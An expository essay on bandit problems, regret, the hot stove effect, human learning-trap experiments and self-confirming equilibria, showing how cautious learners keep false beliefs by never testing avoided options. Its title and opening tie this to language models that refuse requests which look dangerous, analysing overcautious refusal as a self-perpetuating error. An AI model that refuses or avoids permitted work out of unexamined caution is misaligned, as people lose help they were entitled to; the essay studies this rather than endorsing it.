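# When excess caution stops an AI system from correcting its own misconceptions

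## Why a learner's choices decide what it can find out

Learning from experience usually means estimating how good an action is from what happened when someone took it. A learner that avoids an action because it believes the action is bad collects no new evidence about it. If the belief is false, the learner may hold it indefinitely. Statisticians, economists and psychologists have studied this problem. It is also relevant to AI systems designed to be cautious, including language models trained to refuse requests that look dangerous.

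In the simplest case, a learner repeatedly chooses between two options, and each success gives a reward of 1. The familiar default succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 a round on average, and the learner knows this. The unfamiliar option succeeds 60% of the time, but the learner believes the figure is 40%. It therefore chooses the default every round and earns the average of 0.5 it expected. Those rounds provide no evidence about the unfamiliar option, so the learner never corrects its belief and keeps choosing the default. It forgoes 0.1 a round on average, which comes to 100 over 1,000 rounds and 1,000 over 10,000.

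### The bandit problem

This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines once called one-armed bandits. The learner chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and sees only the result of the option it chose. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use the example of a doctor who sees whether a patient responds to the prescribed treatment but never sees what another treatment would have done. They also give an example similar to the two-option case above. One option always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The learner tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the better average. One time in four, the better option gives nothing on its only trial. Its average is then 0, below the other option's 1/2, so the learner never tries it again and gets no new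 results that could correct its estimate. If it saw the results of both options every round, the same learner would soon notice its mistake.

Regret measures the damage. It is how much less a learner earned than it would have by always taking the best option. Over $T$ rounds,

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the true average pay of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the option chosen in round $t$. For the learner stuck on the default this gives 1,000 × 0.6 − 1,000 × 0.5 = 100. Researchers look for learners whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Here it grows in exact proportion. The learner cannot notice this, because computing its own regret would require the 0.6 that it doesn't have.

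The usual remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option partly to find out what it yields. How much exploration it takes depends on how firmly the learner holds its belief. Suppose the learner's prior, its probability distribution over the unfamiliar option's success rate before new evidence, is Beta(4, 6), which is equivalent to ten earlier tries with four successes and six failures. Its estimate is then 4/10, and a single success would move it to 5/11, or about 0.45. If the true rate is 0.6, the learner could expect its estimate to reach 0.5 after about ten more tries and 0.58 after a hundred. Ordinary experience would therefore overturn this belief fairly quickly, and the belief lasts only because the learner never tries the option.

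### Optimism and pessimism about the same option

An estimate of 0.4 is more reliable when it rests on ten thousand tries than on ten. Confidence bounds express this difference. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) sets the bounds at the observed average plus and minus $\sqrt{\eta/n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $\eta$ sets the level of confidence. The true rate lies between them with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-2\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 1.5, that probability is at least 90%, and ten tries averaging 0.4 give an interval from about 0.01 to 0.79.

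Learners with the same data can make different choices. An optimistic learner ranks options by their upper bounds, so it compares the unfamiliar option's 0.79 with the default's known 0.5 and tries the unfamiliar option. A pessimistic learner ranks options by the worst case it still considers plausible, so it compares 0.01 with 0.5 and stays with the default. A greedy learner, which ranks options by their average, compares 0.4 with 0.5 and also stays with the default.

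The optimist and the pessimist differ more in what happens next than in their first choice. Each time the optimist tries the option, its interval narrows. If the option's true value were 0.4 and the observed average stayed there, the upper bound would fall below 0.5 after around 150 observations, and the optimist would give up on the option, having lost about 14 compared with the default. The pessimist's interval never narrows, because choosing the default again adds nothing to $n$. Even if an outsider gave it results averaging 0.6, it would need more than 150 of them before its lower bound rose above 0.5.

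Banihashem and colleagues proved that even optimistic learners, if their intervals have fixed confidence, abandon the better option for good with some probability that falls as the confidence parameter $\eta$ rises. The standard optimistic algorithm avoids this by letting $\eta$ grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

There is still a good case for pessimism. In *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) compared the two rules for a learner that starts with past data and then acts for a number of rounds. With one round to play, the optimist may try an untested option and never get to use what it learns, while the pessimist takes one that the data already show to be decent. Over long runs the optimist does better, because its worst-case regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, while the pessimist's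 grows in proportion to the number of rounds, at a rate that depends on how little data there was on the least-observed option. To prove the pessimist's rate, they built a case much like the one above, in which every option but one gives a fixed reward and the exception is both the best and the least observed. A pessimist that passes over that option in the first round never picks it. The paper also presents a learner that switches between the two rules as a budget for exploration permits.

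### Three forms of caution

Assuming the worst is only one way to be cautious. A pessimist still compares options, and it will take a risk if the alternative is poor enough. For example, if the default gave a reward of 0, it would choose an option with a worst case of 0.01.

Abstention means declining to act or answer, as when a language model refuses a request. In the example, abstaining would be a third option, sitting the round out. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, similarly recommends that engineers whose data cover the relevant situations poorly delay deploying a learned policy until they can collect more. This is sound advice if someone is collecting more data, but a system that abstains until it gets evidence that only its own actions could produce will wait forever.

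A learner can also keep to familiar situations. Sentenac and colleagues mention methods that keep a new policy close to the one that generated the data. This limit does not depend on how much the learner thinks an option is worth. If the limit were strict enough, the learner would avoid the unfamiliar option even if it correctly believed that the option was worth 0.6, so correcting the belief would not change its behaviour.

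In practice, these forms of caution are hard to tell apart. A system that chooses the default a thousand times could be valuing the alternatives pessimistically or following a rule against departing from past behaviour. If abstaining means falling back on the default, it could also be abstaining. Each form of caution ends differently. A pessimistic system will change its choices after enough good results, an abstaining system will start to act once its confidence passes the threshold its designers set, and a system tied to past behaviour needs someone to relax the rule.

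### Learning from a record and learning by acting

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes and cannot add to it. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) argue in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that most practical problems take this form, because experiments in the real setting are often unsafe, illegal or costly. What the learner can find out then depends on coverage, meaning which actions the record contains, in which situations and how often. The weakest condition they list for learning the best policy is that the record include every situation and action that at least one optimal policy would reach. A record of 1,000 default rounds does not meet this condition. Neither an optimist nor a pessimist would change their belief about the unfamiliar option after studying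 that record, so pessimism here is a response to ignorance rather than its cause.

A learner that acts adds to the record with every choice. Steier distinguishes between creating coverage by exploring and inheriting it, in which case the learner can only protect itself against the gaps. He treats coverage as no obstacle once a learner can act for itself, but that holds only if the learner explores. Sentenac and colleagues point out that the pessimistic rule has no exploration built in, and that what the learner knows about the options may not improve however long it interacts. A pessimistic learner can act for ten thousand rounds and know no more about the unfamiliar option than it did at the start. Pessimism makes sense when the record is fixed, but once the learner can act, it can keep the gaps in the record from being filled.

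### What counts as an uncorrected error

An uncorrected error is a false belief that lasts because the learner's own behaviour keeps it from being tested. In *The limits of learning*, the psychologists Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a similar idea, a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. Experience alone doesn't prevent these errors, since a learner could make ten thousand observations that all concern the default.

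Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, formalized the idea as a "decoy", a false description of the options' rewards that ranks an inferior option best but gives that option's reward correctly. If the true rewards are 0.5 for the default option and 0.6 for the unfamiliar one, then "default 0.5, unfamiliar 0.4" is a decoy. A learner that acts on it chooses the default and keeps receiving the 0.5 it predicted. They proved that whenever a problem admits a decoy, a greedy learner that starts with one observation of each option has some chance of getting stuck on the decoy permanently, though the chance may be very small.

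Their work also shows that a learner that knows how the options relate can discover its error about one without trying it. If it knew that the two success rates add up to 1.1, it could work out from the default's rate of 0.5 that the other option's rate is 0.6. Avoiding an option therefore preserves a false belief about it only when nothing else the learner sees provides evidence about that option.

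Some false beliefs persist in this way without doing harm. Suppose the unfamiliar option's true reward is 0.45. The learner's belief that it is 0.4 is wrong, and the learner never tests it, but the default is still the better choice, so regret is zero. A learner with mostly bad options will be slightly wrong about many of them and lose nothing. The term as used here excludes these beliefs because it covers only those that lead to a worse choice.

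A justified decision to stop searching is harder to distinguish from excess caution, because the two look identical from the outside. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) describes the mechanics of a choice between an option with a fixed reward and one with an unknown reward. If a rule decides from the current belief alone, the belief stops changing once the rule selects the fixed option. Whether or not stopping was justified, the rule then selects that option forever, and the estimated probability that the other is better never changes.

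Whether the learner should try the unfamiliar option again depends on how many rounds are left. After four successes in ten tries, it should estimate about a one-in-four chance that the option is better than the default. Averaged over all the success rates it considers possible, knowing the option's true success rate would be worth about 0.024 a round. With ten rounds left, that comes to 0.24 in total, while a single try has an expected loss of 0.1 and reveals very little, so the learner is right to leave the option alone. With 1,000 rounds left, the learner would expect to lose about 10 over a hundred tries and gain a little under 20 afterwards. Not trying the option is then a mistake, and the learner could have worked that out without knowing that the true rate is 0.6.

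Impatience works much like a short horizon. Economists have known since the 1970s that even an optimal learner may settle permanently on the wrong option. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, notes that this result applies to learners who discount future rewards; without discounting, the corresponding rule does lead to complete learning. A learner that discounts heavily can therefore make a good decision to stop exploring even if it is mistaken about the option it gave up. This assumes that the learner is no more confident than its evidence justifies. A learner that was certain of its estimate of 0.4 after ten tries would wrongly see no reason to look further.

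### What the disagreement turns on

Researchers disagree about how often such errors last, whether all of them are worth correcting, and how to correct those that are. Much of this depends on facts about the setting.

A learner can find out that it was too cautious only if declining still lets it see what would have happened. A lender that turns down an applicant never sees whether the applicant would have repaid. A family that calls off a picnic because of the forecast still sees whether it rains, so it can learn that it was too careful.

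The calculations above assumed that a bad try causes a single loss of 0.1 and no lasting harm. Steier gives the example of a clinical trial, which cannot keep assigning patients to a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm converges. Some mistakes are also irreversible, so no later learning makes up for them.

A cautious learner can sometimes learn from data that others collect. Banihashem and colleagues modelled a line of customers who each choose once, after reading the results of everyone before them. When even a small fraction of the customers were optimists, the regret of the whole line came close to that of a line made up entirely of optimists, because the cautious customers could read what the optimists had found. A pessimist with no one ahead of it can learn only from its own results.

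## The view that bad first impressions are never corrected

A learner that has bad luck the first time it tries an option may never try it again. If it has good luck, it will try the option again, and later results will lower its estimate if that was too high. Experience therefore tends to remove overestimates and leave underestimates in place. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. They offered it as an alternative to the usual explanations based on character. A person or firm that avoids risky and novel options may seem afraid of risk or unwilling to change, but any learner that repeats what has worked will show the same pattern.

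Suppose 100 learners in the two-option example each try the unfamiliar 0.6 option once, then keep choosing it as long as its average is at least 0.5, the default's value. About 40 of them see a failure, estimate the option's value at 0 and return to the default permanently. Another 10 or so leave later, after a success and then two failures bring their average down to a third. Eventually about 67 of the 100 abandon the better option, because the chance that failures ever outnumber successes is 0.4/0.6.

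If the unfamiliar option succeeded only 40% of the time, about 40 learners would start with a success and overestimate it. All of them would eventually see failures outnumber successes and return to the default. The average learner would try this option five times and lose 0.5 in total. By contrast, a learner that wrongly drops the option when it succeeds 60% of the time loses 0.1 in every remaining round.

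### Fewer tries instead of none

A bad impression often reduces contact without ending it. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when it cannot fill its vacancies. Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that beliefs remain biased in such cases.

Denrell's main example is a learner that draws payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It draws twice, then draws ten more times if the average of the two is positive, or once more if it is negative. It then averages all the payoffs. The learner gives every payoff equal weight, yet its final average is −0.141 in expectation, and he reports that 58.7% of final averages are below the true value of 0.

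The bias arises because the first two draws carry more weight after a bad start than after a good one. They make up 2 of 12 observations after a good start, or a sixth of the final average, but 2 of 3 after a bad start, or two thirds. Good and bad starts are equally likely, and the first two draws average 0.564 in a good start and −0.564 in a bad one. Later draws average zero, so the final average is, on average, 0.564 × 1/6 = 0.094 after a good start and −0.564 × 2/3 = −0.376 after a bad one. The mean of these two values is −0.141.

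Denrell's general formula covers a learner that makes $k$ first draws, then $h$ more if their average is above a cutoff $c$ and $l$ more if it is not:

$$E[\bar{x}_2] = -\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{k c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\bar{x}_2$ is the final average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. The bias disappears if $h$ and $l$ are equal, and it grows as payoffs become more variable. It is largest when the cutoff equals the true mean, because a cutoff far from the mean puts almost all learners in the same group. In the example, a learner that stopped completely after a bad start would have a bias of −0.235. One more draw reduces this to −0.141, and two to −0.094.

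The result does not depend on the normal distribution. Let $u$ be the true mean, $\bar{x}_1$ the average of the first draws and $n(\bar{x}_1)$ the number of later ones. Then

$$E[\bar{x}_2] = u + k\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\bar{x}_1, \frac{1}{k+n(\bar{x}_1)}\right).$$

If a better start leads to more draws, the fraction gets smaller as $\bar{x}_1$ gets larger, so the covariance is negative and the learner's average is too low in expectation. A learner that draws more from options that start badly has the opposite bias. Denrell also proved that the bias remains when the learner gives recent payoffs more weight.

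### Bayesian learners

A plain average ignores that three observations are weaker evidence than twelve. A Bayesian learner allows for this by staying closer to its prior when it has seen little. Denrell showed that such learners are right on average if they know the prior from which their options' true values are drawn. If that prior has mean $m$, their final beliefs also average $m$, however they decide how much to sample. This is because a Bayesian's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after more evidence, so collecting more evidence cannot shift the average in a predictable direction.

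Most of these learners still end up below $m$. Denrell simulated Bayesians who followed the same sampling rule, with true values drawn from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. When the payoffs also had variance 1, 53.4% finished with a negative belief, and when the payoffs had variance 5, 57.7% did. Learners who start badly collect little further evidence, so their beliefs tend to stay negative but close to zero. Those who start well collect more, and some become confident that their option is very good, so a smaller number of very high beliefs balances the many slightly low ones.

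Denrell describes this as most learners underestimating, but $m$ is the value of the average option, not the one each learner is sampling. In this example, a Bayesian is equally likely to rate its own option too high or too low, because its posterior distribution is symmetric, so the result is weaker evidence of error than the one for plain averages. A Bayesian can still lose a lot by acting on a low estimate, since some of the options it stops sampling are good.

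### How often greedy and pessimistic learners fail

Banihashem and colleagues calculated how often this happens in their line of customers. The line starts with $N_0$ results for each of two options, and learning fails if no customer ever chooses the better one. This can happen when all the initial results for the better option are failures. If that option has a 60% success rate and ten initial results, the chance that all ten are failures is about 1 in 10,000.

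The true risk is much higher. If customers choose by comparing averages and the difference between the options is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the probability of failure is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. Quadrupling the initial data only halves this minimum, provided the difference is still small by that measure. A failure occurs when the better option's initial average is a little too low and the other option's average never falls below it afterwards. Neither event is unusual when the options are similar. If the difference is large, the minimum falls exponentially with the amount of initial data.

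The same minimum holds for any degree of pessimism, provided there is enough initial data for that degree. A pessimist subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each average. Both options start with $N_0$ results, so their margins start out equal. The popular option's margin then shrinks as results come in, while the neglected option's margin stays the same, so pessimism never leads customers back to the neglected option. Pessimists can do worse than the proven minimum. In the researchers' simulations, failures became more common as customers went from optimism to plain averages and then to pessimism.

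Pessimists also do worse when they know one option better than the other. In the two-option example, the learner knows the default's value exactly, so only the unfamiliar option has a margin. After ten tries of the 0.6 option, about 17 in 100 learners who go by averages would drop it. A pessimist with the confidence level used earlier, $\eta = 1.5$, would continue only with at least nine successes, so about 95 in 100 would drop it.

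A few optimists can prevent most of this. If a share $q$ of the customers are optimists, then for a given difference between the options the regret of a line of $T$ customers is at most of the order of

$$T e^{-a\eta} + \frac{\eta}{q},$$

where $a$ is a positive constant. Having fewer optimists increases only the second term, which does not grow with the length of the line. Once the optimists have tried the better option often enough, its margin is so small that even very pessimistic customers choose it.

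Greedy learners do well in some settings. Banihashem and colleagues cite work in which customers with varied needs choose different options and so unintentionally produce the missing evidence. Slivkins and colleagues identified exactly when a greedy learner's average loss per round shrinks to zero in problems with a known structure. Where it does, nearly any other learning rule also succeeds, so the greedy learner's success has little to do with how it chooses.

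### Incomplete learning

A greedy learner always takes the option it currently expects more from, regardless of what it could learn from the others, so it can leave an option untried even if its prior is correct. Suppose a Bayesian learner expects 0.6 from one option and 0.5 from another. Banihashem and colleagues proved that if it chooses greedily, there is at least a 10% chance that it never tries the second option. The expected difference between the options starts at 0.1 and must still average 0.1 across all possible runs. In any run where the learner switches, the difference has fallen to zero or below by the time it does. Because the difference cannot exceed 1, the average can stay at 0.1 only if the learner never switches in at least a tenth of the runs.

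Patience reduces the problem but does not remove it. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild studied a shop that chooses between two prices without knowing how many customers will buy at each. Even with the best possible plan, the shop may settle permanently on the less profitable price. Economists call this incomplete learning, meaning that a learner who goes on choosing forever has some chance of choosing the best option only a finite number of times.

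Stopping can be the best plan in a version of the two-option example. Suppose the learner values each round at 99% of the one before and initially considers every success rate for the unfamiliar option equally likely. After four failures in four tries, it estimates the rate at 1/6, so it expects another try to yield 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 less than the familiar option. Even if that try revealed the true rate exactly, the information would be worth only about 0.0026 a round, or 0.26 over the whole discounted future. This is less than the expected loss of 1/3, so the learner should stop. If the true rate is 0.6, four failures in a row occur 2.6% of the time. A learner that values each round at 99.9% of the one before should stop after seven failures in a row at the latest, which happens 0.16% of the time at the same true rate.

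The learner has reasoned correctly in both cases, but it loses 0.1 a round because of a false belief that it will never see evidence against. A similar situation among several parties is called a self-confirming equilibrium.

### Experiments with people

Psychologists have tested whether people make these mistakes by varying whether participants see the results of the options they turn down. In Rich and Gureckis's task, participants decide whether to approach each of a series of cartoon bees. Approaching a friendly bee gains 1 point, approaching a dangerous one loses 3, and avoiding a bee scores nothing. The bees differ in four features, and only those with a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and a striped body, are dangerous. Someone who knows the full rule earns 12 points for every 16 bees. Someone who avoids all six-legged bees earns 8 and never finds out that half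 of them are friendly.

Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, report that fewer than 25% of Rich and Gureckis's participants learned the full rule if they saw results only for the bees they approached. Most of those who saw every result learned it. In a new experiment by Li and colleagues with 215 adults, 39.1% of the participants who had the original payoffs and saw results only when they approached ended up using a one-feature rule. In 2023, Ostrowski and colleagues repeated Rich and Gureckis's first experiment and found a somewhat smaller effect, 0.46 standard deviations compared with 0.60 originally.

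Li and colleagues also reversed the payoffs, so that people lost 1 point for approaching most bees and gained 3 for approaching the rare combination. Among people who saw results only when they approached a bee, the odds of using the full rule instead of a one-feature rule were about eight times as high with the reversed payoffs. The researchers suggest that frequent losses made people pay more attention. The hot stove effect also predicts this result, because a one-feature rule now leads people to approach bees they should avoid, so they lose points and can see that the rule is wrong.

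Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, manipulated people's first impressions, with about 75 people in each group. When the bees came in random order, 5.3% of the people who saw every result ended up with a one-feature rule, compared with 21.3% of those who saw results only for the bees they approached. When the first 24 bees were arranged so that a single feature seemed to predict danger, those shares were 8% and 42.7%. The misleading start therefore led people to a one-feature rule mainly when they could avoid the evidence against it. A different order, designed to prevent the mistake, did not help, and 28.9% of the people who saw results only for the bees they approached still used a one-feature rule.

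People can also have low expectations of options they have never tried. Guo and Yu (2018), in *Why so gloomy?*, had 107 students play 200 games each, with 15 choices per game among four imaginary fishing holes. Before fishing on a new lake, the students saw a report of catches at 20 places on it. After each game, 32 of the students estimated the success rates of the holes they had not tried. The true average was 67% on some lakes and 33% on others, and the estimates were significantly too low on three of the four lakes. The students still earned only slightly less than an ideal player would have.

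Guo and Yu think the students wrongly assumed that success rates change every few rounds, and that low expectations partly make up for this mistake. They rejected the objection that students left out the holes they already thought were poor, because the underestimates were larger on the richer lakes. That reply is not conclusive, since the students' estimates did not differ significantly between lakes, and anyone who gives much the same estimate everywhere will underestimate rich lakes most. The untried holes had also never produced a bad result, so the study is better evidence of initial pessimism than of the hot stove effect.

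Whether people are seeking gains or avoiding losses may also affect whether they correct a false impression. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, asked participants to draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after misleading early draws had made one bag look better. The false impression did not last when people were playing for gains, but there were signs that it lasted when they were trying to avoid losses. Since the bags were identical, participants did no worse for believing it, so it was not an uncorrected error in the sense used here.

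Missing information only partly explains why people respond slowly when an option gets better. In the experiment described in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, participants who saw the results of both options made the better choice 52% of the time after an improvement and 64% after a decline. When participants saw results only for the option they chose, the figures were 44% and 67%. The gap was 12 percentage points with full information and 23 without it.

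### When more samples arrive

More experience reduces the bias only if the learners who started badly also take more samples. Denrell accepts that an average approaches the true value as the number of samples grows, but in his example a learner draws ten more times after a good start and only once more after a bad one. Raising the ten to 1,000 makes the bias worse, from −0.141 to about −0.188, because it corrects the overestimates more fully. If learners with a bad start also drew 100 more times, the bias would shrink to about −0.005.

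A learner that avoids an option gets more results for it only if something other than its own preference produces them. A shortage of the preferred option can do this, as with the firm that cannot fill its vacancies, but the results may still come slowly. In the two-option example, a learner whose only try failed would need about five more tries on average before its successes equalled its failures. If circumstances forced it to try the option once every 100 rounds, that would take about 500 rounds.

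Other people's results can help correct a bad first impression, but not if everyone avoids the same things. Denrell gives the example of online reviews. Shoppers avoid a product with poor ratings, and only buyers write reviews, so an undeserved bad rating lasts longer than an undeserved good one.

The learner could also wait longer before judging. Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks if learning is slower or less precise, or if the learner remembers past results less reliably. The table shows the two-option example when every learner has to try the unfamiliar option a fixed number of times before being allowed to drop it. After that, the learner keeps choosing the option as long as the option's average result is at least 0.5.

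| Compulsory tries | Learners who drop the 0.6 option at once | Learners who ever drop it | Expected cost of the tries if the true rate is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 17% | 41% | 1 |
| 100 | 2% | 3% | 10 |

About two in five learners still end up on the wrong option after ten compulsory tries. A hundred compulsory tries prevent nearly all of these mistakes, but a learner loses 10 if the option really is worse. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which a learner that is slow to give up on good options is also slow to give up on bad ones.

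## The view that a false belief can agree with everything a learner sees

A false belief doesn't have to come from an unlucky start. A learner can also be wrong about an option and never discover it, however much more experience it gets, because the belief correctly predicts everything its own choices let it see. Game theorists have studied this case closely. People who deal with one another repeatedly learn how others respond to what they do, but rarely how others would have responded to something else.

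### Self-confirming equilibrium

The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. Pierpaolo Battigalli had independently proposed the idea in 1987 under another name. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each party acts in the way that is best given its beliefs, and nothing it observes while everyone behaves this way contradicts those beliefs. Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, also requires the beliefs to be true, including beliefs about what others would do in situations that never arise.

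Suppose a farmer can sell a crop at the local market for 0.5 or send it to a merchant in another town, who decides after delivery whether to pay the agreed 0.6. The merchant would always pay, because it would lose its licence for cheating. But the farmer thinks there is a one-in-three chance of getting nothing, and so expects 0.4 on average from the merchant. Given that belief, selling locally is the best choice, so the farmer does it every year. The merchant never has a crop to pay for, so the farmer never sees evidence against the belief, however long this continues.

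This is not a Nash equilibrium, because the farmer would send the crop if they knew what the merchant would do. If the merchant intended to cheat, selling locally would be the right choice and the two would be in a Nash equilibrium, but the farmer's experience would be the same.

With three parties, false beliefs can sustain an outcome that true beliefs could not. Two business partners earn 0.5 each. Either can take the other to an arbitrator, who would award 1.2 to one of them and nothing to the other. Each partner is sure the arbitrator would favour the other, so neither brings a case. At least one must be wrong, but neither finds out without a case. If both knew the arbitrator's true leanings, one of them would have at least an even chance of winning 1.2, which is worth at least 0.6, and would bring a case.

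The scope for such mistakes depends on what the parties can observe. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) proves that self-confirming and Nash equilibria coincide if all parties see their own payoffs and what they learn about others does not depend on their own choices. The farmer would be in this position if neighbours regularly dealt with the merchant and reported whether it paid. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, proves for a broader class of equilibria that more informative feedback can eliminate equilibria but never adds any.

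### Aversion to unknown odds

A cautious learner can get stuck even without a definite false belief like the farmer's. In the two-option example, suppose the learner has three models of the unfamiliar option, with success rates of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and considers them equally likely. The true rate is 0.6. A learner that averages the models expects 0.6, more than the default's 0.5, so it tries the option. If it then sees 12 successes in 20 tries, the probability it gives the 0.3 model falls from a third to about 2%.

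A learner that assumes the worst expects 0.3 from the option and stays with the default. It never collects the data that would rule out the 0.3 model, so its worst case never improves. Although it considers the true rate possible, it loses 0.1 a round, as much as a learner that is certain the rate is 0.3.

Ambiguity aversion is economists' term for preferring known odds to unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it in 1961 with an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black is less likely. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know.

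Assuming the worst is the extreme form of this attitude. Battigalli and colleagues use a formula that also covers milder forms. If a learner gives model $i$ the probability $\mu_i$, and the option would be worth $u_i$ on average under that model, then its value to the learner is

$$V = \phi^{-1}\!\left(\sum_i \mu_i\,\phi(u_i)\right).$$

The function $\phi$ describes the learner's attitude. If $\phi$ is a straight line, $V$ is the ordinary average. The more $\phi$ curves downwards, the more weight bad models carry. The table applies the formula to the three models.

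| Attitude to the three models | Value of the unfamiliar option | Choice in a single round |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (plain average) | 0.60 | Unfamiliar option |
| Mildly averse, $\phi(u)=\log u$ | 0.55 | Unfamiliar option |
| More averse, $\phi(u)=-1/u$ | 0.49 | Default |
| Worst case | 0.30 | Default |

The default is worth 0.5 in every row because the learner knows its success rate and has only one model of it. Ambiguity aversion therefore lowers the value of the untried option but not that of the default.

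### Why more aversion allows more equilibria

The main theorem of Battigalli and colleagues generalizes this point. If parties see their own payoffs, every self-confirming equilibrium remains one when the parties are more ambiguity-averse, and the greater aversion can add new equilibria.

The proof compares a familiar strategy with an untried one. Someone who has played a strategy for a long time knows its average payoff, so its value is the same whatever their attitude to ambiguity. With beliefs held fixed, the value of an untried strategy can only fall as aversion rises. This gives

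$$V_{\text{more}}(\text{familiar}) = V_{\text{less}}(\text{familiar}) \ge V_{\text{less}}(\text{untried}) \ge V_{\text{more}}(\text{untried}),$$

where the subscripts stand for more and less averse parties. If the less averse party had no reason to switch, the more averse party has none either.

A guessing game illustrates the theorem. A player can opt out and receive a little more than 1, say 1.2. Otherwise the player guesses whether an opponent has chosen heads or tails, at either low or high stakes. A right guess yields 2 at low stakes and 4 at high stakes, while a wrong guess yields 1 at low stakes and nothing at high stakes.

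A player who is neutral about ambiguity always ends up at high stakes. Guessing whichever side seems likelier gives at least an even chance of being right, so the high-stakes game is worth at least 2. A moderately averse player may settle at low stakes. This player learns that the low-stakes game pays 1.5 on average, but never sees how opponents choose at high stakes. An extremely averse player may opt out for good. This player learns nothing about either game, and the worst cases are 1 at low stakes and 0 at high stakes, both below the 1.2 from opting out.

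A player could escape this trap by tossing a coin to decide what to guess, which would win half the time at high stakes and earn 2 on average, whatever the opponents did. This option is excluded by assumption in that example. Tossing a coin doesn't help in the three-model example, because the 0.3 model is the worst one however the learner mixes its two options. Any mixture has a worst case between 0.3 and 0.5, so the learner still does best by its own standard if it always takes the default.

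The theorem also depends on players seeing their payoffs. If a player never finds out whether any guess was right, long experience at low stakes teaches them nothing, and the familiar strategy loses its advantage. Battigalli and colleagues show that in this version an extremely averse player always opts out, while a neutral player never does, so the more averse player's equilibria no longer include the neutral player's.

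The larger set of equilibria still includes every Nash equilibrium, so averse learners don't necessarily end up in bad equilibria more often. Estimating how likely a learner is to get stuck requires a model of how it learns.

*Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2017) studies a single learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, gives some weight to the future and is free to experiment. The paper proves that the learner's actions and beliefs eventually settle, under certain conditions on its beliefs. The final action is the best one for a single round given the final beliefs, and those beliefs include only models that agree with the true one about everything the final action reveals. The learner becomes nearly certain of the odds of each outcome for actions it takes often and stays uncertain about the rest, so it prefers the actions it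 already takes. The paper calls this a "certainty trap".

One example in the paper is an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. The learner bets on a colour and afterwards sees only whether it won. If it always bets on black, it wins a third of the time and never learns how many balls are yellow and how many are green. Yellow could win anywhere from never to two thirds of the time. An ambiguity-neutral learner that considers yellow and green equally common has a reason to try yellow, because it could keep betting on yellow if it won often. Ambiguity aversion weakens this reason. If the learner saw the colour of each ball drawn, it would learn the proportions whatever it bet on. The paper uses an example to show that more aversion makes the best long-run choice less likely, which does not establish how large the effect is in general.

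### Learners that doubt all their models

The parties in the 2015 theorem may hold false beliefs, but they never consider that the truth might lie outside all of their models. Formenti studied parties who worry about this possibility, known as misspecification. Such a party starts from a model that fits its observations and considers how badly things could go if the truth were somewhat different. It penalizes each departure from the model, so possibilities further from it count for less. The smaller the penalty, the more the party fears that the model is wrong. For these parties, greater aversion can eliminate an equilibrium.

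In Formenti's counterexample, a player can take a guaranteed 0.5 or choose an action that pays 1 if the opponent goes left and 0 if the opponent goes right. The opponent always goes left, and the player sees this every round. The player values the risky action at

$$\min_{0\le p\le 1}\left\{p+\lambda(1-p)^2\right\},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the opponent goes left and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ the minimum is 0.75, so the player keeps choosing the action that pays 1. With $\lambda = 0.4$ the minimum is 0.4, so the player switches to the guaranteed 0.5.

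The comparison fails because the player here distrusts even a long record. In the 2015 theorem, such a record establishes the value of the familiar action, so aversion lowers only the value of the untried one. Here, aversion lowers the value of every action whose payoff depends on the opponent, and the familiar action's payoff happens to depend on the opponent more than the untried one's does. The player sees what the opponent does whichever action it takes, so missing evidence is not a factor.

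Formenti recovers the original result by assuming that parties see their own payoffs and that, for each action, they consider only departures from a model that would produce the same observations as the model would when they take that action. Doubt can then no longer change an action's expected payoff under any given model. Formenti points out that these parties behave as if they no longer had the fear of misspecification that made them different.

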